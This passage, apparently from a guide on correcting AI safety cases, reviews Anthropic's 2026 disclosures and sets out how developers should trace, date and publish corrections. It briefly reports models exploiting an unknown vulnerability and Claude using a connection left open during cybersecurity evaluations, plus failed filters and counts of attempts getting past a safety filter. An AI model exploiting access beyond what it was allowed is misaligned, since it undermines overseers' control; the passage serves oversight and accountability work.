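The second event is easy to overlook because nothing has gone wrong at the developer's own company. But Anthropic looked for its own incidents only because of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown vulnerability, while Claude used a connection that somebody had left open, so a search limited to OpenAI's exact fault would have found nothing.

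Reopening a case doesn't always mean withdrawing the model. The author should first stop any harm that may be continuing. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the day it found suspicious transcripts, before it knew how many incidents there were, and it cut off the contractors' unauthorised access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The author can then apply the removal test to the failed item. If the conclusion holds without that item, a correction in the next regular update may be enough. Otherwise, the author should publish a warning immediately, even if the investigation will take months.

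By this standard, Anthropic was slow to correct the February rating. The gap closed in April, but the corrected rating appeared on 14 August. If the company already understood the gap in April, it left a published rating in place for about four months despite having good reason to doubt it. A short dated notice would have been enough to warn readers while the transcript review continued.

### Finding every claim that used the failed work

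The search should begin with the provenance records, which show where the author cited the item and what other outside parties took from it. A figure may appear in the safety case, the summary, a system card and another evaluator's report. The author needs to search all of these for the figure itself, because somebody may have copied it without naming the source.

In its August report, Anthropic reassured readers about misalignment partly by citing a mechanism for keeping certain material out of training data. Elsewhere in the report, it disclosed that filters meant to exclude transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour had failed for several generations of models. Before publication, Anthropic had given a Claude model access to internal documents and asked it to review the misalignment section. Within 24 minutes, it pointed out that the exclusion mechanism had failed repeatedly. Anthropic called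 the model's criticisms fair and published them, but said it had not had time to address this one in more detail. AI reviewers are well suited to this kind of search, which mostly involves comparing long documents, but a developer's own model is not independent.

A search for citations would not have found the contractor gap, because the February report never cited the vendors. The author therefore also has to start from the new fact and check which existing claims it contradicts. In this case, 50,000 people had used the models without classifiers, which contradicts the obvious reading of the claim about manual vetting and weakens any claim that depends on real-time classifiers or on a lack of alerts. This check takes longer than a text search and requires somebody who understands the argument.

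The next step is to check other work that might have the same fault, starting with work by the same outside party and then similar work that others did under similar terms. Anthropic applied this reasoning to itself when it wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Suppose a developer uses several vendors and thinks there is an 80% chance that it chooses them well, in which case 5% are unsound, and a 20% chance that it chooses them badly, in which case 40% are. The chance that a given vendor is unsound is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. If the first vendor it checks proves unsound, the chance that it chooses badly rises from 20% to 67% (8% / 12%), and the chance that the next vendor is unsound rises from 12% to about 28%. These figures are invented, but in any example of this kind one failure is a reason to trust the unchecked vendors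 less. A full correction therefore includes lowering confidence in the other vendors as well as replacing the failed item.

### Publishing and dating the correction

Anthropic's change logs are a reasonable model for small corrections. The day after publishing its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected the findings from Eleos AI Research in two sections to match the evaluator's latest version. The log entry includes the date, the outside party's name and the section numbers, but not what changed in the findings, so anyone who had cited them would have to compare the two versions.

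An entry in the alignment risk update for the same model is more informative. In it, Anthropic clarified that red-teamers had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Readers can see that the original claim was too broad and judge whether their own argument depended on the full system having been tested.

Corrections to ratings need particular care because different changes can involve the same few words. In June 2026, Anthropic changed the alignment risk in the summary of its Mythos 5 system card from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. In an August report, it raised its misalignment rating from very low to low. This was a new judgement that reflected uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, though Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating. In the same report, Anthropic corrected its February rating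 for chemical and biological weapons, also from very low to low, which *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

Corrections to different claims are easy to confuse. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) cites the February correction as a reason to doubt the misalignment rating, although that correction concerned a different threat. A correction should therefore name the claim, give the old and new wording, and state whether the author was wrong at the time or has since changed its mind. Anthropic did most of this in its September system card, which gives both misalignment ratings, explains the change, and refers readers to the August report.

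The Larkfield example can show what a full correction might look like. Suppose the developer has relied on Larkfield's test to claim that its filter stops at least 99% of skilled attempts, and Larkfield then finds a fault in its scoring program. The developer could write:

> Correction, 12 June 2026. On 9 June, Larkfield told us that its scoring program had missed 18 successful attempts to get past version 4 of our filter. The correct count is 20 successes in 1,000 attempts, not two. We have now read all 1,000 transcripts and agree with the new count. Our claim of 4 May that the filter stops at least 99% of skilled attempts was wrong. We now claim 97%, which is too low for public release, so we restricted the model to vetted customers on 10 June. It had been open to the public for 37 days. We are searching the logs from that period for misuse and will publish the result by 31 July. Larkfield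 used the same program to test our fraud filter, so our safety case will not rely on that filter until someone has rescored the test.

The notice gives separate dates for the original claim, the discovery, the action and the correction, so readers can work out how long they relied on a false figure and how quickly the developer responded. The developer should attach the notice to both the old and new versions of the safety case, since people will keep following links to the old one. It should also send the notice to anyone it knows has cited the result, including Larkfield's other clients if they may have the same problem. It should keep the old text available, because someone who made a decision in May may need to show what they had read.

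Developers have reasons to avoid such notices. Anthropic's disclosures brought it critical headlines and questions from Congress, while a company that never looks for such faults has nothing to announce. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. That does not mean Anthropic's rivals have fewer gaps, and a reader comparing two safety cases should not count published corrections against the developer that made them. thezvi found some of the revelations alarming but ended up with a moderately better view of Anthropic, assuming it was not hiding anything worse.

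That assumption is hard to test, because a correction usually comes from the same company that made the mistake. Anthropic's own staff decided that the 62 transcripts contained no clearly concerning misuse, and when the August report appeared, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review of it. But for the three incidents in Irregular's environment, Anthropic began arranging a review by METR, with access to all the transcripts. An outside team should also review the 1,197 transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged, which would not take very long to read.
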